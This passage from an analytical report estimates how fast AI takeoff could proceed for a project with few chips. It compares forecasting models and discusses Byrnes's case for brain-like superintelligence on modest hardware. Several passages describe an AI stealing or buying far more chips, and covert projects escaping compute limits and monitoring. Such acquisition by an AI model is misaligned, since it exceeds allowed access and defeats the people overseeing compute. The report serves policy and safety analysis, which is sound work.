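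The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these methods may help small models most. That would help a project with few chips, though it would also make the methods poor evidence about progress in models large enough to matter for an intelligence explosion.

The argument is strongest for the Transformer and mixture of experts, which the experiments did not cover. These two account for most of the estimated gains, and their classifications rest on published work. Later work supports the classification of mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues treated its gain as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies that put it at 7-fold and 20-fold, and both found that it grows with compute.

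### Whether 90% of progress depends on scale

People who debate how to slow AI development sometimes say that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, usually as a reason not to worry about small laboratories. The figure is close to the 88% from the scaling experiments. Multiplying the published estimates in the table above also attributes 86 to 89% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to compute-dependent methods. In the guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the preprint, put the share at perhaps 99%.

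These figures are less independent than they look, because the Transformer dominates all of them. It accounts for 72% of the total in the scaling experiments. A single invention is weak evidence about what share of future advances will depend on scale. The experiments also cover only pretraining up to 2023, so they leave out training models to reason at length, which produced much of the progress since.

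The share of the gain that depends on scale also varies with what one counts. The scaling experiments account for a 3,360-fold gain, 6.5 times less than the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. If the remaining factor of 6.5 came from better data that helps equally at every size, the share would fall from 88% to 72%. If mixture of experts is counted among the methods that depend on scale, the share would rise from 88% to about 96%.

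A gain that depends on scale can still be large for a small project. Given the scaling exponents of the LSTM and the early Transformer, a tenfold cut in compute reduces the Transformer's advantage by a factor of only 2.1. The table shows the total gain since 2012 with this reduction applied.

| Training budget | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^22 operations | 3,360 times |
| A tenth | about 1,600 |
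| A thirtieth | about 1,100 |
| A thousandth | about 350 |

A developer who trained with 1.3 × 10^21 operations instead of 1.3 × 10^22 would have received about 91% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, as in the 90% claim. The claim is therefore roughly right about pretraining but a poor guide to how much of the gain a developer would lose by cutting compute tenfold. It is a much better argument about very small training runs, because the total gain at 10^16 operations is only about 20-fold.

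Scale matters more for how fast a project can improve while its hardware stays fixed. Using an earlier version of the scaling study with gains up to 2025, Forethought compared developers whose compute budgets followed the trend among notable models with a developer who stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold for the first group, doubling about every 7 months, and 155-fold for the developer at fixed compute, doubling about every 13 months. Even the 155-fold gain came almost entirely from the Transformer.

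This lengthens takeoff for both a small project and a leading company with fixed hardware, but it doesn't necessarily change the ratio between their takeoff times. If larger training runs caused part of past progress, r is lower than the usual estimates suggest, although software progress faster than threefold a year would raise it. Ho thinks the net effect makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, but he gives about a 15% chance that software could improve by five orders of magnitude in a year.

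### Using and finding advances with fewer chips

In the examples so far, a small project can use every advance but gains less from some of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. In their model, capability rises in proportion to the quality of the algorithms until it reaches the square of the training compute, and then stops. A project with a tenth of the compute would have a ceiling a hundred times lower, and research could not raise it. They chose this model to show the logic, not because the data support it.

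They also point out that people look for methods that suit the compute they have. Academic labs already work on making better use of small runs, and AI systems improving themselves on fixed hardware would have strong reason to do the same. Past advances may depend on scale partly because companies expected their budgets to keep growing and chose research accordingly.

A project might also miss methods that look useless in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some may even do harm at small scale and help only in large runs. But the Transformer was already better than the LSTM in runs of 10^15 operations, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the basic version in the original 2017 paper took only about 3 × 10^18 operations to train. Chinchilla scaling is a better example of an advance that doesn't show up in small tests, since its benefit is close to zero at 10^20 operations.

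These amounts are tiny for a project with 87,000 H100s, a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, these chips would perform 10^20 operations in about three seconds and 1.3 × 10^22 in about six minutes. In three months they could complete a run of almost 3 × 10^26 operations. For comparison, the largest runs up to 2025 had probably just passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such a project could have found every advance discussed here. It would miss only advances whose value shows up in runs larger than it could complete, and nobody has measured how many of these exist.

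DeepSeek's experience supports this. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours under American export controls, while Meta used about 31 million for a comparable model. Josephson notes that the most valuable methods in DeepSeek-V3 were compute-dependent, so a shortage of chips had not kept the company from using them. The project with 87,000 H100s could supply 2.8 million chip-hours in less than a day and a half.

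Josephson thinks large companies keep an advantage because they can run many intermediate-size experiments, each on dozens or hundreds of H100s, to judge what will work in larger models. A project with 87,000 H100s could run several hundred such experiments at once. A project ten times larger could run ten times as many, so the smaller project would make discoveries more slowly at every scale, but its size would not put particular discoveries out of reach.

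A project with fixed compute would be in a worse position if the leaders' budgets kept growing. Forethought compares scale-dependent methods to pools of ideas that open up as training runs get larger. The project would have to keep searching pools that others have already explored, while its rivals moved on to new ones that might also contain better ideas. An intelligence explosion that began after another hundred-thousandfold increase in training compute could then go faster than past progress would suggest, even if hardware stopped growing at that point.

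Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the progress in reasoning and coding, may also have a threshold. A model learns from its successes, so it must already be good enough to succeed sometimes. Forethought cites several studies in which small models improved much less than large ones, but no one has cleanly measured how the benefit changes with compute. If the threshold is real, a project that starts from nothing would have to train a good enough model first, while the threshold would matter little to a project that keeps a large trained model after losing most of its chips.

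These findings also affect how long a limit on the size of training runs would remain useful. *The Closing Window* warns that if efficiency keeps improving, developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years. At the rate Forethought calculates for runs of a fixed size, the same reduction would take more than three and a half years. A developer that can distil a stronger model may achieve it much sooner, because neither rate accounts for how much easier it is to copy a capability than to discover it.

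## How forecasting models arrive at a takeoff time

To turn a rate of software progress into a takeoff time, a forecaster has to decide how much progress separates the two milestones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years and a 100-fold gap takes two. Published models use different values for the size of the gap and for how much AI speeds up the research that closes it. Some also include growth in the project's hardware during takeoff.

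### Closing a gap in effective compute

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy set the pattern for later models. It built on an earlier forecast, Bio Anchors, in which algorithms and hardware improved at steady rates. In Davidson's model, both improve faster when people invest more in them, and AI takes over part of the research before it can do all of it.

Davidson defines takeoff as the period between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. His best guess is that the later AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. Some evidence suggests a smaller gap. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', and tripling a model's size, with training data to match, takes about ten times the compute. But AI is unusually good at some tasks, such as those with plentiful training data or easily checked answers, so it may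 automate 20% of tasks long before it can automate the rest.

The model's median time for closing the gap is three years, which means effective compute grows about 21-fold a year on average. Rising investment supplies part of that growth, and automation adds to it, slowly at first. Davidson's conservative guess is that AI will have automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research when takeoff begins, making progress about 1.3 times as fast. His more aggressive guess is 40%, which would make progress 1.8 times as fast. The speedup grows as AI takes over more tasks, and in the simulations automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

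Hardware matters most in the fastest scenarios. Davidson gives a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, and in those cases developers rapidly move a larger share of the world's chips into training. He assumes that AI able to do everything would take around 10^36 operations to train with 2020 algorithms. If it took 10^31, he would raise the chance to 40%, partly because takeoff would start sooner, when developers could still move many more chips into training.

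A project with fixed hardware would have to get all four orders of magnitude from software. That would take four years at a steady tenfold gain per year, or more than eight years at a threefold gain, though automation would shorten both times. If the project also had to train its first model with a tenth of the usual compute, it would start another order of magnitude behind.

### Dividing human effort by a research speed-up

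In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) instead measured the gap in years of human work. They wrote the forecast for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project. For each pair of milestones, they estimated how long people would need to get from one to the next without AI's help and with a fixed stock of chips. They then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

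The models start with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding of the company's best programmer 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all AI research. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher.

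| Milestone | Median date | Research speed-up | Human-only time to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | |

The forecast compresses about 118 years of human research into 13 months. During the first gap, the speed-up rises from 5 times to 25 times, with a middle value of about 11, so four years of human work take about four months. The same rough calculation gives three months for the next gap and less than two for the last, for a total of about nine months. The published median is longer largely because the estimates are heavily skewed towards delays. For the last gap, the 80% interval for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million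 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the first speed-up by separating coding from the rest of research. They guess that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast as the company's staff. But researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next, so research overall would go only about five times as fast. The figure of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher is based mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about imaginary situations.

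The calculation holds hardware constant, so it has no term for the number of chips. With a smaller fleet, people would need more years to cover each gap because they could run fewer experiments. The AI speed-up that those years are divided by would also shrink because the project could run fewer copies. The starting milestone, the superhuman coder, depends on compute too. With a tenth of the compute and the same staff, 5% of the fleet would run only three copies per researcher, so a model that qualified at the leading company would not qualify at the smaller project.

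Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 30% chance that the skills a superhuman coder lacks would take substantially more compute to train than coding did, unless algorithms improved. They estimate that people would then need about five years to reach the next milestone, compared with two if the missing skills took no more compute. A project with few chips would have the most trouble in this case, because it would need better algorithms to make up for both the extra compute these skills require and its smaller training runs.

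Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* answers the objection that fixed compute would prevent a rapid takeoff. About half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so if algorithmic progress became ten times as fast while compute stayed fixed, overall progress would be five times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on research becoming ten times as fast without more experiments, which is the point in dispute.

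### Modelling research skill

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the model described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Takeoff in the new model runs from automated coder, a slightly easier milestone than superhuman coder, through top-expert-dominating AI to superintelligence.

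The model divides a company's compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and automated coders. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the company completes. Multiplying throughput by research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gives research effort, which enters the growth law for software:

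growth rate of S = research taste × experiment throughput × S^(−β)

Research taste improves as models do. If m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, then with hardware and throughput held constant

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)

When m is larger than β, progress accelerates even though the company runs no more experiments than before. With Lifland's parameter values from December 2025, this happens in 38% of simulations. Many of the others still reach superintelligence quickly, and the median time to get there from automated coder is five years.

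Like r, m and β do not depend on how many chips a project has, so a small project is as likely to accelerate as a large one. Once coding labour is abundant, throughput rises with experiment compute to the power of 0.65. The 4.5-fold loss of research effort behind the sixfold estimate follows from this exponent.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added the training rule behind the sixfold estimate to this model, so a discovery helps only after the company has spent compute using it. The change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The group made it while studying *Plan A*, and notes that it lets the model predict the effects of policies that reduce compute.

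The update moved some other parameters in the opposite direction. Lifland raised his median for how quickly AI's research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, after seeing a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo's value was already 3, which helps explain why he expects a faster takeoff.

The forecasters then adjust the model's results by hand. In December, Lifland's own median time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years and Kokotajlo's was 1.5 years, compared with five years in the simulations. In the August update, Lifland says he shortens his takeoff estimate mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs better chips, builds more of them and automates the wider economy. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, caps the length of takeoff in most of his simulations for a similar reason. He also gives a 25%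 chance that unforeseen delays rule out any takeoff shorter than six months.

A covert project with no source of new chips would gain little from these hardware improvements, so the unadjusted five years is a better starting point for it than Lifland's two. Even five years is too short, because compute keeps growing in the simulations.

*GATE* (2025), which Epoch AI hosts as an interactive simulation, goes furthest in linking AI to the economy. It connects compute, algorithms and automation with economic output and investment, so automation can raise output and thereby pay for more compute. Users choose the assumptions about technology and investment, which makes *GATE* better for comparing scenarios than for producing a single takeoff time. The link from output to investment also matters little for a small project, whose supply of chips depends more on how many it can obtain and hide than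 on economic growth.

### When only compute drives research

At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that researchers' labour, whether human or AI, does not limit progress in algorithms at all. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. They use two equations:

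Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is the efficiency of algorithms, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Training and experiment compute have grown roughly together, so the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and training compute both end up proportional to that of the company's total R&D compute. Both compute and the time horizon grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025. If that pattern continues, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

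Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tests part of its model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same but training compute differs. Across 30 data points, the time horizon rose about 2.8-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. This supports the step from compute to capability but does not test whether research depends on experiments alone. The data also showed some sign of diminishing returns. The paper calculates that,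 if these are real, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

An appendix adds human researchers to the second equation. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Human researchers make little difference because their number grows slowly. AI labour could grow much faster, but the model leaves it out. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this omission rules out a software intelligence explosion and that their forecasts apply only until one begins.

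In this model, a project that always has a tenth of the leader's compute follows the same path as the leader, but later. The delay is the time the leader's compute takes to grow tenfold, which is about two years if it triples every year. A project whose compute stops growing does much worse, because its algorithms improve more and more slowly.

A simple calculation shows how much leaving out AI labour changes a forecast. Suppose software initially improves 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, with β at 0.5 and λ at 0.6. In one version, only experiments contribute to research. In the other, AI labour that grows with software gets half the weight, as in Forethought's simulation. Both versions hold compute fixed and ignore training and any initial jump when AI takes over research.

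| Research inputs | Hardware | First tenfold software gain | Second tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | full fleet | 3.5 years | 10.9 years |
| Experiments only | a tenth | 13.7 | 43.5 |
| Experiments and AI labour | full fleet | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Experiments and AI labour | a tenth | 9.3 | 14.7 |

AI labour makes the second tenfold gain about three times as fast. Cutting compute tenfold makes every gain take four times as long in both versions, because both use the same λ.

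### Which differences come from compute

| Model | Start and end | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | grows | 3 years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | superhuman coder to superintelligence | fixed | about 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's parameters, December 2025 | automated coder to superintelligence | grows | 5 years |
| Lifland's own forecast, December 2025 | automated coder to superintelligence | grows | 2 years |
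| Kokotajlo's own forecast, December 2025 | automated coder to superintelligence | grows | 1.5 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | present day to month-long tasks at 50% success | growth slows after about 2028 | 2033 instead of 2029 |

The shortest takeoff comes from the only model in the table with fixed hardware, so hardware growth can't be why it is faster than the others. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure takeoff from when AI has mastered coding, whereas Davidson measures it from when AI can do 20% of cognitive work. When Davidson counts only AI research tasks, he gives just a 30% chance of going from 20% to full automation in less than three years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume far larger research speed-ups.

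With Kokotajlo's parameters, the AI Futures Model gives a takeoff time of about four years if compute is fixed and 1.33 years if it grows. The 2025 forecast also holds hardware fixed but gives about one year, so most of the difference between the two fixed-compute estimates must come from new assumptions about research.

The delay in the time-horizon paper comes entirely from slower compute growth, and its size depends on the assumption that AI labour cannot make up for the slowdown. If AI labour began to speed up algorithmic progress by 2028, the delay would be shorter.

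### How much depends on judgement

The most detailed criticism of the AI Futures Model concerns its complexity. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters. He finds that one of them, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the automated coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate it well.

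Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and assumes that AI never fully automates AI research. Its median date for 99% automation is late 2032. It does not model takeoff, because it leaves out the superhuman research taste that drives progress after that point in the AI Futures Model. Kwa concludes that the larger model's results still hold when it is considerably simplified.

Kwa's model also provides a rough check on the sixfold slowdown. In the model, research effort depends on human labour, which automation multiplies, and on compute raised to a power between 0.52 and 0.88. At the midpoints of his ranges, a tenfold cut in compute slows research by a factor of 4.9. Putting this factor and his midpoint for β, 0.65, into the earlier takeoff formula gives a slowdown of about 6.5. The extremes of his ranges give 4.3 and 8.7. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kwa describes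 his parameters as educated guesses drawn from other forecasting models and asking around.

Kwa and Lifland also disagree about how labour and compute combine. Lifland rejects the simplest formula, in which neither input becomes a hard limit, because it implies that infinite compute would bring infinitely fast progress even with a fixed workforce. METR's note replies that infinite compute might well allow developers to reach superintelligence within weeks, and that the choice of formula has little effect because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period in question. The choice would matter more for a project that lost most of its chips but kept a large human staff, because its ratio would change by another factor of ten.

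The August 2026 update largely accepted Kwa's point about time horizons. The AI Futures Project wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses" and added two other ways to date the automated coder milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers). All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. However, this agreement bears only on when takeoff starts, not on how long it lasts.

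The uplift method also relies on thin data. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The gain would then take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. The main evidence for the doubling time is two surveys at Anthropic, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling time of about two months. But the earlier survey covered heavy users of the company's coding tool and reported a median, while the later one reported a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to other researchers' impressions.

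Estimates of research taste rest on even less evidence. The AI Futures Model originally assumed that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and it extends the same pattern to AI. Under that assumption, an AI nine standard deviations above the human median would choose experiments about 50 times as well as the median researcher. Kwa says he has no idea whether that is right. Lifland has replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, which slows its growth, and that a survey of 12 people fits the assumed pattern within the human range. Takeoff depends on taste above that range, where nobody has data.

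Kokotajlo and Lifland concede much of the general criticism. In a disclaimer added to their 2025 forecast, they say it relies substantially on intuition, and argue that there is too little evidence to forecast takeoff any other way. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, were given the same task and were more cautious. Their median for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher was 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

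The AI Futures Project has also compared *AI 2027* with events and estimates that AI progress has been about 70 to 90% as fast as predicted. That is a respectable record for a detailed forecast, but the comparison covers only the period before a superhuman coder exists. It therefore does not test the speed-ups of 25, 250 and 2,000 times that produce a one-year takeoff.

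## Could a new kind of algorithm make large compute unnecessary?

The estimates so far assume that AI keeps improving through roughly the methods that companies use today. If a very different algorithm could reach superintelligence on a handful of chips, the project that found it could lose nine tenths of its hardware and hardly slow down. Few people who work on AI safety expect this, but if it happened, limits on compute would do little.

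### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The idea is older than large language models (LLMs). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI gains when it uses its improved intelligence to improve itself again. He compared this return to k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a nuclear pile. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

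The first such pile, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because some neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The equivalent delay in AI is the time needed to turn an improvement into a better system, which is years for a new chip factory but much less for new software.

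Yudkowsky describes three positions:

- Fizzle (k below 1): each gain in performance takes exponentially more computation than the last, so reinvestment soon stops paying.
- Combustion (k slightly above 1): AI gradually speeds up an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny share.
- Explosion (k far above 1): one AI improves itself much faster than the rest of the world can improve AI.

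His argument for an explosion draws on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence does not seem to require exponentially more effort. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, so its growth should be much faster than human economic growth.

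Yudkowsky calls this account of evolution heavily oversimplified. It also combines improvements in hardware and software. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees', but a project with a fixed stock of chips could copy only the improvements in design. In his explosion scenario, the AI may also buy or steal access to orders of magnitude more hardware, so the scenario is partly about getting more chips quickly.

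The critique *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* argues that brains are already fairly efficient and that intelligence needs compute in predictable amounts. One reader replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out humans' leap past other animals. Another took a middle position and expected software to improve by one to three orders of magnitude before slow hardware changes limited it. On that view, a roughly hundredfold gain would take 6 to 12 months, whereas some intelligence explosion scenarios involve a gain of 10,000-fold or more within days.

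### Byrnes's case for a few chips

Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed recent case for superintelligence on modest hardware in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He does not think LLMs will ever become superintelligent, and guesses that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance assume that they will. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain.

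Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts with almost no knowledge. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small. Yet people with this same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which our ancestors evolved to do. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet.

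Byrnes expects researchers to find the new algorithm by experimenting with small models and publishing the results. Once it does anything that looks like general intelligence, he thinks superintelligence will take 0 to 30 more person-years of research and at most two years of calendar time. In *AI 2027*, the same gap takes millions of person-years of research. He expects a fast takeoff even without AI improving itself, because he thinks the remaining steps will be easy for people too.

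Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level, though he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build a superintelligence. Proposed treaties that limit large training runs would not affect projects of this size, and he thinks knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only marginally.

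The short takeoff depends partly on when he starts measuring it. He thinks that the new approach is probably 5 to 25 years away and that most of the difficult research comes before it looks impressive. A covert project would have to do that research first unless it could learn of the discovery from a published paper.

### What the brain comparison shows

A common estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. Over 30 years, or roughly 10^9 seconds, that comes to about 10^24 operations. An H100 is also rated at about 10^15 operations a second, so 1,000 of them at 40% use could perform that many in about a month. The project in the earlier examples, with 87,000 H100s, would need less than eight hours.

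The brain figure is very uncertain. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) starts from a report in which Joe Carlsmith estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and that each is worth 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 10 H100s |
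|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 7 hours | 27 days |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 3 days | 9 months |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 27 days | 7.5 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 7.5 years | 750 years |

Byrnes expects training to adult human level to take perhaps a couple of weeks. On ten H100s, that would be about 5 × 10^21 operations, half the lowest figure in the table and 200 times less than the usual estimate. His claim therefore requires an algorithm that learns with much less computation than the brain seems to use.

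Byrnes thinks this is realistic because copying what the brain computes should take far less computing power than simulating its neurons. A similar gap exists in video game emulation. A programmer who tried to reproduce a 1990 Nintendo console exactly struggled to make the games run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while less faithful programs had managed on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes suggests that the saving for the brain might be a factor of 100, but he doesn't derive that number.

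Memory may matter more than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, then raised the limit to about 100 after considering people who have memorised thousands of books. A hundred gigabytes is too much for one gaming card but would fit on two H100s. He estimates that an AI that needed memory for every synapse would require 10 to 100 terabytes, which would take roughly 125 to 1,250 H100s.

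The comparison shows that human-level learning is physically possible with about as much computation as a modest cluster can supply, but not that anyone can write the program. The brain's starting structure evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime figure does not include that process. The genome limits how long the description of the algorithm can be, but even a short description can take a very long time to find.

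Searching for the algorithm would also use compute. If researchers had to train each candidate for a full lifetime to judge it, at 10^24 operations each, 1,000 H100s could test about 13 candidates a year and 87,000 could test more than 1,000. A project with few chips would be at a severe disadvantage unless the right algorithm stood out in tiny experiments, as Byrnes expects.

The calculation also leaves out training data. Children learn by acting in the world and seeing what happens, and a developer would need recordings or simulations that teach as much. Running the chips a hundred times faster wouldn't speed up real-world practice by the same factor.

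The compute needed to run a brain-like AI also doesn't determine the compute needed to train one. Raising a person to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. For AI built with current methods, Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that the ratio of training compute to a year's running compute might be several hundred million. For an AI that runs at 10^15 operations a second, a ratio of 300 million would imply a training run of about 10^31 operations, tens of thousands of times as large as the largest runs up to 2025. Byrnes thinks the ratio for a brain-like algorithm would be close to 20.

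Even if training took little compute, the number of chips would limit what the resulting AI could do. Byrnes imagines a million superhuman minds thinking very fast. At 10^14 operations a second each and 100 times human speed, they would need about 25 million H100s, more than the world's stock at the end of 2025. Ten H100s would run about 40 such minds at human speed. The full hundredfold saving would cut the 25 million to 250,000, still a very large fleet. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to get more chips by stealing them, so his scenario depends on poor security elsewhere as well as on a better algorithm.

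### Whether such leaps happen

The AI Futures Project considers this scenario unlikely because there have been few large leaps in architecture that work with far less compute than the leaders use. People have also tried to build brain-like AI for decades without success, which suggests that it is hard, though the group says advances in neuroscience might make it easier.

Byrnes agrees that such breakthroughs are unusual in fields with a lot of money at stake, but he argues that simple ideas can still take a long time to find, as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin did. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is a better comparison because many able people have worked on it. Its proof may be short, but the long record of failure is a reason to doubt that anyone will find it in a particular decade.

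This objection is mainly about when the discovery will come, not how fast takeoff would be afterwards. If the discovery is equally likely at any point in Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years, there is a 25% chance that it comes within ten years. Someone who gave Byrnes a one-in-ten chance of being right about the algorithm would then put the overall risk during a ten-year agreement at 2.5%.

Past gains from larger training runs are weaker evidence against Byrnes than they first appear. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, but that the Transformer was already better in very small runs. Byrnes points out that the two designs have different curves relating compute to performance, so a third design could have another. He is right, but this gives no reason to expect the next curve to be thousands of times better.

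### Many small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson has long objected that progress comes from many small innovations spread across the economy, not from one great insight. Yudkowsky attributes roughly the combustion position to him, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. If Hanson is right, a small group that found a promising new algorithm would still need thousands of further improvements, and larger organisations would have time to catch up.

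Byrnes replies to this kind of argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to how developers size their models, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made LLM training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 had cost seven years earlier. He suggests this breakdown:

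| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would not depend on collected training data the way LLMs do, so he counts only the factor of 12.5 from algorithms and tuning. If the first version lacked all of those gains, it would need 125 H100s instead of ten, which is still a small cluster. But the breakdown is a rough guess, and Byrnes calls the history of LLMs weak evidence about a different kind of AI. A hundredfold saving from software and data over seven years also looks a lot like the accumulation of small gains that Hanson describes.

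### Whether the first version would need a large cluster

In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt expects inefficient versions of any new approach to come first, and to be useful at large scale long before an efficient version runs on a gaming GPU. He thinks that more than a year before that point, someone with a much larger cluster would train a system that automates much of AI research. His argument does not depend on LLMs reaching superintelligence.

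Suppose the first useful version needed 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, Greenblatt's example of an early stage. Training it would take 10^27 operations, which is about a month of work for OpenAI's 870,000 R&D chips, about ten months for the project with 87,000 chips and 75 years for a group with 1,000 chips. The leaders would train it first, and their AI could then help make the algorithm more efficient. A small project would benefit only if it could copy the improvements.

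Byrnes argues that a gradual takeoff would need some obstacle that lets AI built with the new approach do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think of one. Greenblatt thinks the obstacle is the work needed to close that thousandfold gap. LLMs also have a simple core, which he thinks a 30-page guide could explain, but making them as good as they are still took years of research.

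Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about imitation. LLMs become useful early by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would have to learn almost everything for itself, so it would be nearly finished before it could do anything that LLMs can't. Greenblatt expects developers to combine the new algorithm with imitation, or with LLMs themselves, and to get useful but weaker systems sooner. Byrnes doubts that the combination would outperform LLMs.

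Another reader argued that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. If there were 20 parts, researchers might build a useful AI with a few of them and need years to find the rest. Byrnes responded that an AI with parts missing would probably be worse than an LLM and attract little attention. His response becomes more plausible as LLMs improve, because a new approach has to be more complete before it stands out.

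The game of Go gives some evidence about how far human level is from superhuman level. Byrnes compares his brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which learned to play without human examples and took little extra work to go from skilled to far better than any person. Greenblatt estimates that this step took 30 to 300 times as much compute, based on data from a closely related program. At that ratio, if ten H100s were enough for skilled human level, 300 to 3,000 would be enough for superhuman level.

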